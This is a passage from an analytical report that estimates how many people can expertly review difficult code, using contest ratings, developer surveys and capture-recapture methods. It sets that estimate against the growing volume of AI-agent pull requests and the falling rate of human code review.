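| 2400 (grandmaster) | 0.8% | about 700 |
| 2600 | not given | about 300 |
| 3000 (legendary grandmaster) | 0.07% | about 60 |

The figure for 2600 is an interpolation. The count falls from 700 at 2400 to 60 at 3000, or by about a third for every 100 points if the rate is constant. This leaves about 300 people above 2600 and 200 above 2700. Two papers allow a rough check. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) estimates that the company's o3 model would have ranked among the top 200 active competitors, and *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites reported ratings above 2700 for o3 and a related model. Together, these figures fit the interpolation.

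The size of the top group depends heavily on who counts as active. The tracking site clist.by listed 1,251,402 Codeforces accounts by January 2025, about 14 times the number of active users. A percentile from one list also can't be applied to another. *CodeElo* (2025) gives percentiles for all human participants in November 2024, and a rating of 1678 was enough for the top 7%. Among the active users in the 2024 post, the top 6% began at 1900.

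Inactivity also removes some of the strongest programmers from the active list. Codeforces' top ten in May 2026 included Benq (first, with a rating of 3792), VivaciousAubergine (second), strapple and Um_nik. None of the four appears among the leaders in oanor's *GET /v1/top*, a data vendor's copy of the active list from September. The other six have exactly the same ratings in both lists. Nobody loses that much skill in four months, so the missing four had most likely gone too long without a contest.

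Current ratings can also understate people's ability. The first eight competitors in the September list were on average about 370 points below their personal bests. One of them, tourist, had fallen from 4009 to 3428. Under the rating formula, someone rated 3428 has only a 3% chance of finishing above someone rated 4009. A peak is partly luck, so a competitor's ability probably lies between their current and peak ratings, but a list of people now above 2400 will miss many who were once well above it.

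Other errors make the count too high. One person can have several accounts, although requiring six contests should exclude most accounts that people open and abandon. If a tenth of the accounts above 2400 were duplicates, there would be about 630 people instead of 700. Competitors can also cheat with AI systems. A 2026 system would be strong enough to make someone a grandmaster, but such cheating should not have inflated the March 2024 count. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released two months later, gets a rating of only 592 in tests by Zheng and colleagues, far too low for a grandmaster.

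The rating list is a better starting point than a survey. *FAIR* (2025) reports a survey of 207 competitors about AI in contests, of whom 32 (15%) had ratings of at least 2100. Applying that share to the 89,352 active users would give nearly 14,000 people, more than twice the number who were above the lower threshold of 1900.

Contests are also far more popular in some countries than in others, so the number of grandmasters in a country is a poor measure of how many good programmers it has. Medal lists can undercount strong programmers in the top countries, because the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly contest for school students, allows each country only four contestants. In 2026 the Chinese team finished 1st, 3rd, 13th and 38th out of nearly 400 contestants, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). China's fifth-best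 student would probably have won a medal as well.

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, is only a partial check on these numbers. In some of its contests, called heuristic contests, competitors look for the best approximate answer to a problem that is too hard to solve exactly, such as scheduling a factory. *ALE-Bench* (2025) gives statistics for people who had entered at least five AtCoder contests. Those rated 400 to 499 had entered 5.7 contests on average and performed at a level of 614, while those rated 1000 to 1099 had entered 9.3 and performed at 1045. AtCoder thus appears to keep ratings low for people with few results, so a cut-off of 2400 there would mean something different from 2400 on Codeforces. The two communities also overlap, as maroonrk, who is third on the September list, gives AtCoder as his organisation.

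### Solving problems and judging code

A high rating is strong evidence that someone can design a correct algorithm quickly. In *The Reason You are Bad at Codeforces* (2024), a competitor divides the skill needed for contests into three parts: noticing useful properties of the problem, applying known methods, and writing and debugging code fast. A reviewer of hard algorithms needs at least to notice those properties and know how to apply the methods.

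But contest problems leave out much of what makes review difficult. A contest problem is fully stated, and the program usually fits on a page or two. When Trae changed Django's escape() function, the fault was in another function that the task didn't mention. A grandmaster who didn't know Django would have no special advantage in finding it. Contest code is also short-lived, so competitors get little practice judging whether other people could maintain a program.

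Codeforces has one direct test of finding faults in other people's code. During many rounds, competitors can "hack" each other's solutions by supplying an input on which the program fails. Suppose a program should make an amount from as few coins as possible, and it always takes the largest coin that fits. With coins worth 1, 3 and 4, it makes 6 as 4 + 1 + 1, although 3 + 3 uses fewer coins. A competitor could hack this program by submitting those coin values and the amount 6.

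In an ordinary round, a successful hack earns 100 points and a failed one loses 50, so an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above one in three. Because of this penalty for false alarms, hacking is the part of a contest closest to the proposed test for expert reviewers. But a rating doesn't show how good someone is at hacking, because Codeforces adds hacking points to the points for solving problems, and someone can become a grandmaster without ever hacking a solution.

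The share of each competitor's hacks that succeeded would be a better measure. It still wouldn't show what fraction of faults competitors detect, because they choose which programs to attack and lose no points for faults they overlook. A researcher could test whether ratings predict review skill by giving the same faulty changes to 50 grandmasters and 50 working developers with no contest record. Some changes should be to algorithms and others to larger systems, since any advantage the grandmasters have may disappear outside algorithms.

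### Medallists as judges of AI systems

Zheng and colleagues used olympiad medallists as expert judges. Their benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, contained 584 problems from leading contests when they published it in June 2025. They collected the problems as the contests took place, before solutions appeared online, so that models could not have learned the answers in training.

The medallists labelled each problem by the kind of thinking it required. Some problems depend mainly on knowing a standard method, some on a long derivation, and others on a single insight that makes the rest easy. The medallists also compared 125 failed submissions from o3-mini, an OpenAI model, with 125 from people with similar ratings, and worked out line by line why each failed.

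The model's mistakes were more often in the underlying idea, and writing code was one of its strengths. It often failed even on the sample inputs printed in the problem. Models in general did badly at problems that require splitting the input into many cases, and they often gave confident but wrong explanations of their solutions. A reviewer who relied on those explanations would have accepted programs that didn't work.

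This is good evidence that medallists can diagnose faults in algorithms. But they already knew that every submission had failed the hidden tests so, like the firms that check Claude's vulnerability reports, they were explaining known failures and did not have to find them.

Testing a new contest problem is closer to reviewing code than competing is. Zheng and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which a coordinator and at least two expert testers try to get wrong or slow programs past the hidden tests, and improve the tests until no program they know to be faulty passes. Experienced testers may therefore be better candidates for expert reviewers than competitors with slightly higher ratings.

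### AI systems now win the contests

No model tested on the 2025 benchmark solved any of its hard problems, those rated above 3000, and the best model solved 53% of the medium ones. Models have improved very quickly since then. Later that year, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, where the best human team solved 11.

In December 2025, an agent from the Japanese start-up Sakana AI beat all 804 human competitors in a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) puts the cost of running the agent at about $1,300. The win was weak evidence that the agent was generally better than human competitors, since it had placed between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests and its overall rating would have ranked it 66th among active users.

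The results from the summer of 2026 are much stronger. In July an OpenAI system competed against 12 human finalists at the AtCoder World Tour Finals and won both divisions, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Psyho, who had beaten OpenAI's model in the heuristic division a year earlier, guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the new system's score in that division. In the algorithm division, the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that no finalist solved problem C or problem E. OpenAI sponsored the event, but its system had no internet access.

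A month later another system beat every contestant's score at the IOI. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model scored 535.4 points out of 600. The best student scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12. The system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. The developers ran the evaluation themselves, but they did so during the contest, when the problems were new.

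Ginsburg's results also show how much an AI system can gain from checking its own work when feedback is available. On the 2025 IOI problems, extra training raised a smaller model's score from 130 points to 291. Repeatedly writing, testing and revising solutions then raised it to 468, accounting for more than half of the total gain. This method suits contests because scores quickly show whether a revision helped, while a kernel maintainer often gets no such feedback until a machine crashes.

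### Checking a solution one could not have written

If AI systems can solve problems that defeat the world's best competitors, human reviewers will increasingly have to judge programs they could not have written. They can often do this for algorithms. A reviewer who cannot find an efficient solution may still be able to write a slow one that tries every possibility, run it and the program under review on thousands of small random inputs, and compare the answers. This can show that a program is wrong even if the reviewer does not understand how it works. For the coin program, it would find the error at the amount 6 almost immediately.

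Comparing a program's answers with those of a slow program on small inputs can't show that the program is right, because some faults appear only on large inputs. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. A program that squares its input this way fails when the input exceeds 46,340. Tests with numbers below 1,000 would miss the fault, and the slow program may take years to finish on inputs large enough to reveal it.

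A proof can cover every input. Suppose the coins are worth 1, 5 and 10. Five 1s can be swapped for a 5, and two 5s for a 10, so the payment with the fewest coins has at most four 1s and one 5. These add up to at most 9, so 10s must cover as much of the amount as they can. The 1s add up to at most 4, so a 5 must be used if 5 or more is left. The largest-coin rule does this, so it is always right for these coins. Someone who would never have thought of this argument can still check each step.

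Proofs of hard algorithms are much longer than proofs of simple ones, and one wrong step can invalidate them. The reviewer also has to check that the code does what the proof describes. By the rating formula, a competitor rated 2400 would solve a problem of difficulty 3000 about 3% of the time. The same competitor probably has a much better chance of spotting a flaw in a proposed solution, especially with the author's proof and a slow but correct program to test it against. So probably more people can check the hardest algorithms than the 60 or so who were rated above 3000.

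This advantage carries over poorly to other expert code. Writing the slow program requires an exact specification of the correct output, which is rarely available for a change to a kernel or a database engine.

The 700 grandmasters of 2024 are a reasonable basis for estimating the number of expert reviewers of hard algorithms. If only about three in ten could pass the proposed test, there would be about 200 reviewers. The upper estimate also includes people who no longer compete. If grandmasters stay active for five years on average, about 140 leave each year, or 2,100 over 15 years. Adding them to the current 700 gives 2,800, and doubling that to allow for people who compete only on other sites gives 5,600. A range of 200 to 6,000 seems reasonable, although some of these people now work as systems engineers or auditors. The upper end is probably too high because it assumes that everyone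 would pass and that Codeforces had as many grandmasters 15 years ago as in 2024.

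## Combining the counts into one range

The ranges for systems engineers, auditors and competitive programmers add up to between 2,200 and 71,000 people. This total counts some people twice because the groups overlap. It also mixes two kinds of figure, since the lower ends of the ranges for auditors and competitive programmers already exclude people who would fail the reviewing test, but the range for systems engineers includes everyone who might pass it.

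It is safer to estimate the number in two ways and compare the results. A top-down estimate starts from all professional developers and narrows them to those who could pass the test. A bottom-up estimate starts from the counted groups, removes duplicates and adds people who appear on no public list.

### From the total down

The top-down estimate is a product of three numbers:

expert reviewers = professional developers × share who work on expert code × share of those who pass the test

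The middle case is JetBrains' count of 20.8 million professional developers. The low case is 18 million, which allows for the average error JetBrains reports, and the high case is SlashData's 36.5 million.

The share who work on expert code is harder to find. JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem Data Playground* estimates that 501,000 of India's 2.85 million professional developers, or 17.6%, work on system software. But respondents could choose several kinds of software, and developers chose an average of 1.9 of the seven most common kinds. If people divide their time evenly among the kinds they choose, system software takes up about 9% of the work. Much of that work is routine, so 9% is the high case, and 3% and 1% are guesses for the middle and low cases.

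India may also be unrepresentative because only about 9% of its professional developers are 40 or older, compared with 24% worldwide according to the same dashboard. If older developers do more of the work on kernels and compilers, India's share will be lower than the world's.

Nobody has measured what share would pass. The success rates in the experiments by Braz and colleagues are only a loose guide, because faults in expert code are harder to find and specialists should do better in their own area. The middle value of 5% is a guess, and the true share could easily be 1% or 25%.

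In the table, "inferred" means calculated from data with a stated method, and "assumed" means guessed. The last column shows the result of changing one input at a time while keeping the others at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis | Expert reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional developers | 18 million | 20.8 million | 36.5 million | Inferred | 27,000 to 55,000 |
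| Share working on expert code | 1% | 3% | 9% | Assumed, with a survey as a guide | 10,000 to 94,000 |
| Share of those who pass | 1% | 5% | 25% | Assumed | 6,000 to 156,000 |

The middle values give about 31,000 expert reviewers. The share who pass moves the answer most, and the number of developers moves it least.

### How the uncertainty grows

Multiplying all the low values gives 1,800 people, and multiplying all the high values gives about 820,000. This range is too wide because three independent inputs are unlikely to be badly wrong in the same direction.

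Suppose an estimate is "uncertain by a factor of 3" if there is a 90% chance that the truth lies between a third of it and three times it. Suppose also that the errors are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow the usual bell curve. Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms, and the spreads of independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the inputs are uncertain by factors f₁, f₂ and f₃, the product is uncertain by a factor of

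F = exp(√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)²))

If all three factors are 3, each logarithm is 1.10, so the exponent is 1.10 × √3, or 1.90, and F is about 6.7. Multiplying the three factors would give 27, but the chance that all three inputs lie above the tops of their ranges is only 5% × 5% × 5%, or one in 8,000.

For the top-down estimate, the factors are about 1.75 for the number of developers, 3 for the share working on expert code and 5 for the share who pass. The formula combines these into a factor of 7.6, so the estimate of 31,000 has a range of about 4,000 to 240,000. The 1.75 is too wide on the low side, because the true number of developers is unlikely to be that far below JetBrains' figure, but this makes little difference to the range.

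Testing real engineers would narrow the range much more than a better census of developers. The share who pass accounts for 63% of the variance in the logarithm of the answer, and the number of developers for 8%. Knowing the exact number of developers would reduce the overall uncertainty only from a factor of 7.6 to a factor of 7.0. If tests narrowed the uncertainty in the pass share from a factor of 5 to a factor of 1.5, the overall uncertainty would fall to a factor of 3.7.

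The formula also assumes that the errors are independent, which isn't quite true. A broader definition of "working on expert code" includes more people who would fail. Counting everyone who writes any device driver might raise the share of developers who meet the definition from 3% to 9%, but lower the share of those who pass from 5% to 2%. The product would then rise only from 0.15% of developers to 0.18%, so the real range may be somewhat narrower than the calculated one.

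### Estimating the people on no list

A bottom-up estimate has to allow for people who aren't on any list. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Researchers use the same method for people who are hard to count, with lists of names in place of catches. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) cites studies of heroin users in the Australian Capital Territory and marijuana growers, among others.

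*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives a short derivation of the simplest version, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. Suppose one list has n₁ people, another has n₂, and m people are on both. If everyone is equally likely to be listed, the share of the second list that also appears on the first (m/n₂) should be about the same as the share of the whole population on the first list (n₁/N). Solving for the population gives

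N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In an invented example, a list of 1,000 credited kernel reviewers and a list of 600 speakers at kernel conferences have 60 names in common. One in ten speakers is also on the reviewer list, so the 1,000 reviewers should be about a tenth of the population, making the population about 10,000. The two lists contain 1,540 different people, so about 8,460 are on neither.

The same method can estimate how many faults a pair of reviewers missed. If one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same, the formula gives 20 faults in total. The reviewers found 16 different faults, so about 4 remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both reviewers tend to find the easy faults.

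The answer depends heavily on the number of shared names. With 50 instead of 60, the kernel example gives 12,000, and with 70 it gives about 8,600. With none, the formula fails because it divides by zero. Chapman's correction avoids this and reduces the error when lists are short:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the kernel lists, this is 1,001 × 601 / 61 − 1, or about 9,860. The uncertainty comes from the variance:

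Var(N) = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

The square root of the variance is about 1,150, and adding and subtracting 1.96 times that gives a 95% interval of 7,600 to 12,100. If the lists were a tenth as long, with 100 and 60 people and six shared names, Chapman's formula would give about 880, with an interval of roughly 330 to 1,430. Short lists are therefore of limited use even when every assumption holds.

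### When the two lists mislead

*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* gives four conditions for the method. The population must stay the same between the two lists, the researcher must match people correctly, being on one list must not affect the chance of being on the other, and everyone must be equally likely to be listed.

Expert reviewers would be difficult to match, because many use their real name in kernel work and a nickname on a bounty site. If a researcher missed 20 of the 60 people who appear in both, the estimate would rise from 10,000 to 15,000.

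The last two conditions are even less likely to hold. Kernel conferences tend to invite people already known for their reviews, so the same prominent people appear on both lists. Suppose the true population is 10,000, of whom 2,000 are prominent.

| | People | On the reviewer list | On the speaker list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 2,000 | 800 (40%) | 400 (20%) | 160 |
| Less visible | 8,000 | 200 (2.5%) | 200 (2.5%) | 5 |
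| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 165 |

The lists are as long as before, but they now share 165 names. The formula gives 1,000 × 600 / 165, or about 3,600, which is about a third of the true number. Within each row, being on one list has no effect on the chance of being on the other, so the error comes entirely from combining people who are easy to list with people who are not.

One listing can also lead directly to another, for example when organisers choose speakers from the review credits. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* describes a similar effect in health and welfare studies, where people who have enrolled once are more likely to be included again. Either kind of positive dependence makes the population estimate too low. In *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), two automatic classifiers flagged 49 and 56 markets, with 30 in common,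 and Chapman's formula gave a total of about 91. Because the classifiers tended to flag the same markets, the study used the 91 to examine what they missed and did not treat it as a reliable total.

A range can allow for the dependence if the researcher is willing to guess its strength. The odds ratio compares the odds of being on the second list for people on the first with the odds for everyone else. It is 1 if the lists are independent and above 1 if they favour the same people. The number of people on neither list is

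odds ratio × (n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / m

For the lists that share 165 names, an odds ratio of 1 gives a population of 3,600 and an odds ratio of 4 gives 10,200. The odds ratio in the invented population is about 3.9, but a real researcher wouldn't know that.

Two lists alone are not enough to test for dependence, as *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out, but a third can help. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* matched three sources of breast cancer cases in pairs and got estimates of 958, 814 and 766. The highest came from matching cases found by screening with cases that medical teams had discussed. Cases in one of these sources were less likely to be in the other (odds ratio 0.52), so the overlap was too small and the estimate too high. Combining these two sources into one list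 and matching it against the third gave 803.

Lists of experts in unrelated subjects have an extreme form of the same fault. Suppose there are 5,000 expert reviewers of kernels and 5,000 of smart contracts, and one list has 1,000 of the kernel reviewers while another has 600 of the smart contract reviewers. If only three people are on both lists, the formula gives 200,000 people instead of about 10,000. The overlap is small because few people work in both subjects, so it is almost no help in estimating how many work in each.

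The remedy is to use two lists for each subject, estimate the number of people in each, and add the estimates. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* made separate estimates for subgroups when the deaths in its two sources differed in features such as age or region. For expert reviewers, the lists would be short and the intervals wide, and the total would still need to be corrected for specialists counted twice because they work in two subjects.

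A single list can also provide an estimate if it shows how often each person appears. *singleRcapture* (2024) is designed for this kind of data. If review credits follow a Poisson distribution with the same average for everyone, the number of people with no credits is the square of the number with one credit, divided by twice the number with two. If 400 people had one credit and 160 had two, about 500 would have none. Since some people review far more than others, the true number would probably be higher.

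None of these methods can find people who have no chance of being listed. For example, an engineer who reviews only a car maker's private code will never get a kernel credit, and counting more releases won't change that. The allowance for closed work therefore has to be a guess.

### From the lists up

The bottom-up estimate starts with 1,000 to 8,000 active reviewers of open-source systems code. The middle value of 3,000 assumes 1,000 for Linux and twice as many for other projects. The low case assumes that there are as many systems engineers working on closed code as there are open-source reviewers, the middle case assumes twice as many, and the high case assumes four times as many. The high case gives 32,000 closed-code engineers, the same number as the earlier calculation from company headcounts.

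The middle case assumes that half of these engineers would pass. That share is much higher than in the top-down estimate because these engineers already review difficult code, while the top-down group includes beginners. For auditors, the middle value of 5,000 is five times the low value and a fifth of the high one.

The number of active grandmasters is the only input here from a direct count, so the table labels it "measured". The estimate multiplies this number by a guessed factor that allows for failures at the low end, and for former competitors and other contest sites at the high end.

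| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis | Expert reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source systems reviewers | 1,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 | Inferred | 8,600 to 11,700 |
| Systems engineers on closed code | 1,000 | 6,000 | 32,000 | Assumed | 7,200 to 21,200 |
| Share of systems engineers who pass | 25% | 50% | 100% | Assumed | 7,500 to 13,500 |
| Security auditors who pass | 1,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 | Assumed | 5,900 to 27,500 |
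| Active grandmasters | 700 | 700 | 700 | Measured | no change |
| Expert reviewers per active grandmaster | 0.3 | 1.5 | 8 | Assumed | 8,700 to 13,600 |
| Share removed as duplicates | 20% | 10% | 0% | Assumed | 8,400 to 10,600 |

In the middle case, 4,500 systems engineers, 5,000 auditors and 1,050 competitive programmers pass. Removing 10% as duplicates leaves about 9,500 people. Using all the low values gives 1,400, and using all the high values gives 71,000.

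Combining all the low values or all the high values is more reasonable here than in the top-down estimate, because the pass shares are probably correlated. If the test is harder than expected, fewer people in every group will pass. The full range may still be a little too wide, since the number of closed-code engineers is unrelated to the number of auditors.

The number of auditors who pass affects this estimate most, followed by the number of engineers working on closed code. Overlap between the groups matters much less. Even if one person in five were a duplicate, the total would fall by only about 1,100.

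### The combined range

The top-down estimate is about 31,000 and the bottom-up one about 9,500. They differ by a factor of 3.3, well within the uncertainty of each.

The overlap of the two ranges, 4,000 to 71,000, is a poor combined range because it narrows as the estimates move further apart, which makes the answer look more precise when they disagree more. A better middle value is the geometric mean of the two estimates, about 17,000. This is the square root of their product, and it suits estimates that may be off by some factor.

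Each estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 7.5. Averaging them would reduce the factor to about 4 if their errors were independent, but would leave it at 7.5 if they shared all their errors. The guesses about who would pass draw on the same few experiments, so the estimates share much of their error, and a factor of about 6 seems reasonable. This gives a combined range of 3,000 to 100,000 expert reviewers.

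Expert reviewers make up an estimated one in 7,000 to one in 200 of the professional developers in JetBrains' total, with a middle value of about one in 1,200. The range is too wide to distinguish 15,000 expert reviewers from 20,000, but it makes one million very unlikely, since that would be ten times the upper end.

### Common errors

Four errors can put an estimate well outside this range, or make a reasonable total misleading:

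- Applying a percentile to GitHub accounts. The 225,000 people calculated earlier from one account in a thousand are more than twice the upper end of the range. GitHub gained about 45 million accounts in a year, so this method would also have added 45,000 expert reviewers. The error shows when the estimate rises because more people have signed up.
- Adding overlapping lists. Someone who reviews Linux patches, works for an audit firm and is a grandmaster on Codeforces would count three times. To check for this, add a list of people who have already been counted. If the total goes up, the method isn't removing duplicates.
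- Treating one expert as able to review every kind of expert code. If 17,000 people were spread evenly over 50 specialisms, each would have 340, and in reality some would have far fewer. The error shows when an estimate offers the same reviewers for a filesystem change as for an encryption routine.
- Reading a job title as proof of skill. The earlier calculation from principal engineers gave 970,000 people, nearly ten times the upper end. The error shows when a count changes because an employer has changed its titles. At the company studied by He and colleagues, promoting every staff engineer to principal would raise the count from 16 to 71 without anyone becoming a better reviewer.

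## Comparing the range with the volume of AI-written code

GitHub's users merged 1.3 billion pull requests between October 2025 and September 2026, according to @IT's account of the latest *Octoverse*. That is about 3.5 million a day, excluding spam, GitHub's own staff and accounts it can identify as bots. Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* (2026) gives 402 million for 2024 and 538 million for 2025, so the total rose by a third in one year and then more than doubled.

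If the 20.8 million professional developers JetBrains estimates shared the 1.3 billion merged pull requests a year equally, each would review about five a month. At half an hour per review, that would take under three hours a month. If only the 17,000 expert reviewers in the middle of the combined range shared them, each would have to review about 6,400 a month. Even with 100,000 expert reviewers, each would have to review more than 1,000 a month.

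### The rate in September

The current volume is higher than the yearly average. Agents started 110 million pull requests in September 2026, more than 40% of that month's total according to @IT, so the total was less than 275 million. In March, agents started about a sixth as many and their share was 17%, which implies a total of roughly 108 million.

Pull requests with no sign of an agent also increased, from about 90 million in March to as many as 165 million in September. Either people opened many more themselves, perhaps with AI tools that leave no trace, or GitHub failed to recognise some agents. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu* (2026) gives about 4 million agent pull requests for September 2025. If GitHub counted them the same way both times, the number grew about 27-fold in a year.

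Not all pull requests are merged. Kumari (2026), in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*, reports that nearly four times as many were merged in September as a year earlier. GitHub's 2025 report gave an average of 43.2 million merges a month, so there were probably around 170 million in September 2026, or about eight for each professional developer.

The number of commits has grown even faster, but it is a poor measure of reviewers' workload. A commit is one saved set of edits, and a pull request can contain dozens. Tom's Hardware reports 2.9 billion commits in August and 7.4 billion in September, but reviewers probably didn't have two and a half times as many decisions to make.

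### The share that would overload the experts

Most of these changes don't need an expert reviewer. If there are E expert reviewers, each can review c changes a month, and developers merge V changes a month, the experts can keep up as long as the share of changes that need one is no higher than

s = E × c / V

If an expert spends half of a 160-hour month on review and takes an hour per change, then c is 80, and the table gives the highest share the experts could review.

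| Monthly volume | 3,000 experts | 17,000 experts | 100,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 million (merged, average for the year) | 0.22% | 1.3% | 7.4% |
| 170 million (merged, September) | 0.14% | 0.8% | 4.7% |
| 275 million (opened, September, at most) | 0.09% | 0.5% | 2.9% |

Nobody has measured the share of changes that need an expert. In the middle case of the top-down estimate, an assumed 3% of professional developers work on expert code. If 3% of changes also touch such code, and one in ten of those is difficult enough to need an expert, then 0.3% of all changes need one. At the average volume for the year, that is about 325,000 changes a month, or 19 for each of 17,000 experts. If there were 3,000 experts, each would have 108 changes a month, which is more than they could read, and if there were 100,000, each would have about three.

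Reviewing 19 changes a month would be easy for an expert with time to review 80, but most have less time than that. By the rough calculation for version 7.0 of the Linux kernel, most credited reviewers did between 4 and 16 reviews in a release cycle of about ten weeks, or two to seven a month. Some of their work leaves no tag, so the true figure is higher. If the average expert reviews eight changes a month, every percentage in the table falls to a tenth of its value, and 17,000 experts can't keep up with a share of 0.3%. Requiring two expert readers for each risky change would halve the percentages again.

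The 0.3% may be too high for GitHub. About 55% of commits since June went to new repositories, according to @IT, and few new repositories are likely to contain a kernel or a database engine. But GitHub's count also misses expert code kept elsewhere. Linux developers, for example, send most of their patches by email, although the 14,251 changes in version 7.0 would add very little to a monthly volume of 108 million.

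Agents also seem less common in some of the languages used for expert code. @IT reports that GitHub detected AI involvement in 40% to 44% of merged pull requests in TypeScript, Python and Rust, but in only 21% to 34% in Java, C# and C++. The high figure for Rust matters because new systems code is increasingly written in Rust.

### Three times the changes, one and a half times the reviewers

A study by He and colleagues followed one company through a similar increase. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

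AI tools probably didn't cause the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using the tools, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. Two other methods gave smaller estimates, one of them not statistically significant. But reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, partly because more developers were active, while the number of people who reviewed code grew only 1.5 times.

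The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with only approvals without comments stayed at about half. The table applies these shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests.

| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
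| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers therefore commented on about two thirds more pull requests, even though the share of pull requests that received comments fell by almost half. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the average per person rose only slightly. This fits the finding that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Approvals without comments nearly tripled, and pull requests that no person reviewed increased ninefold. The share of pull requests with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, so a machine had checked many of those that no person reviewed.

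The company kept pace without making careful review faster. Across all merged pull requests, the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For those with a written human comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. The overall time fell because more changes bypassed the people who write these comments.

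This company was an unusually favourable place to use AI tools because it paid for unlimited use and had many new repositories. The gain in output was small and not statistically significant in repositories created before 2022. An older company might therefore see fewer extra changes, but it might also have fewer people who understand the code well enough to review them.

### What flat reverts can and cannot show

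A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one. At this company, reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests after the increase than before. If reviewers had begun to let through many faults that broke the product within days, that share would probably have risen. The lack of a rise is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

The revert rate is much weaker evidence about faults that appear slowly. Suppose developers revert 2% of changes, always two months after merging them, and the number merged each month doubles in that time. Of 1,000 changes merged in the first month, developers later revert 20, but by then they are merging 2,000 a month, so the revert rate is only 1%. If the share of bad changes had doubled to 4%, there would be 40 reverts among 2,000 changes, and the revert rate would still be 2%.

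A rise in rare faults would also be hard to detect from the revert rate. If the share of changes containing a fault that only an expert could find doubled from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the revert rate would rise by at most a tenth of a percentage point. It wouldn't rise at all if nobody noticed the faults, or if developers fixed them with new changes instead of reverting the old ones.

He and colleagues also looked for such repairs. In the week after an AI-authored pull request was merged, its author was more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. The likelihood of opening a new feature rose by nearly the same amount, so the increase in fixes seems to reflect more activity in general rather than more repairs in particular. The check misses faults that someone else fixed, and it doesn't show whether a fix concerned the earlier change.

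AI-authored pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts. This means developers rarely used AI tools to undo changes, but the figure doesn't measure how often they had to undo changes written with AI.

### Two studies of unreviewed agent code

Two studies of public GitHub projects appear to disagree about how often people review agent-written changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded human review for 84% of agent-written changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that by February 2026 about 12% had no human review, compared with about 14% of human-written changes.

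| | Duma and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | At least 100 stars | At least ten stars, with both agent and human pull requests |
| Changes | 33,596 agent pull requests, not limited to merged ones | Merged pull requests from 2,860 repositories |
| Period | A dataset first described in 2025 | Monthly rates to February 2026 |
| Counts as human review | A recorded comment by a person | Any human review, including by the developer who started the agent |
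| No human review | 84% | Over 50% in mid-2025, about 12% in February 2026 |

(Stars are a rough measure of popularity, since users award them to projects they like.)

Much of the gap comes from the choice of projects. When Duma and colleagues looked only at projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests in their data, 69.9% of the agent-written ones and 69.2% of the human-written ones had no recorded human review. In the remaining projects, the rate for agent-written pull requests was about 90%. The 84% therefore reflects both how people treat agents and the inclusion of projects where people leave few comments on anything.

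The definition of review matters at least as much. Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone read it and approved it silently. By that rule, the share without human review at He's company would have risen from 61% before the increase to 79% afterwards, instead of from 11% to 32%. The rule undercounts review, but a silent approval is poor evidence that anyone read the code carefully.

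Under Agarwal and colleagues' looser definition, a developer who starts an agent and then comments on its pull request can count as a reviewer. They also give a breakdown by who took part, using averages that weight every project equally.

| People in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
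| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |
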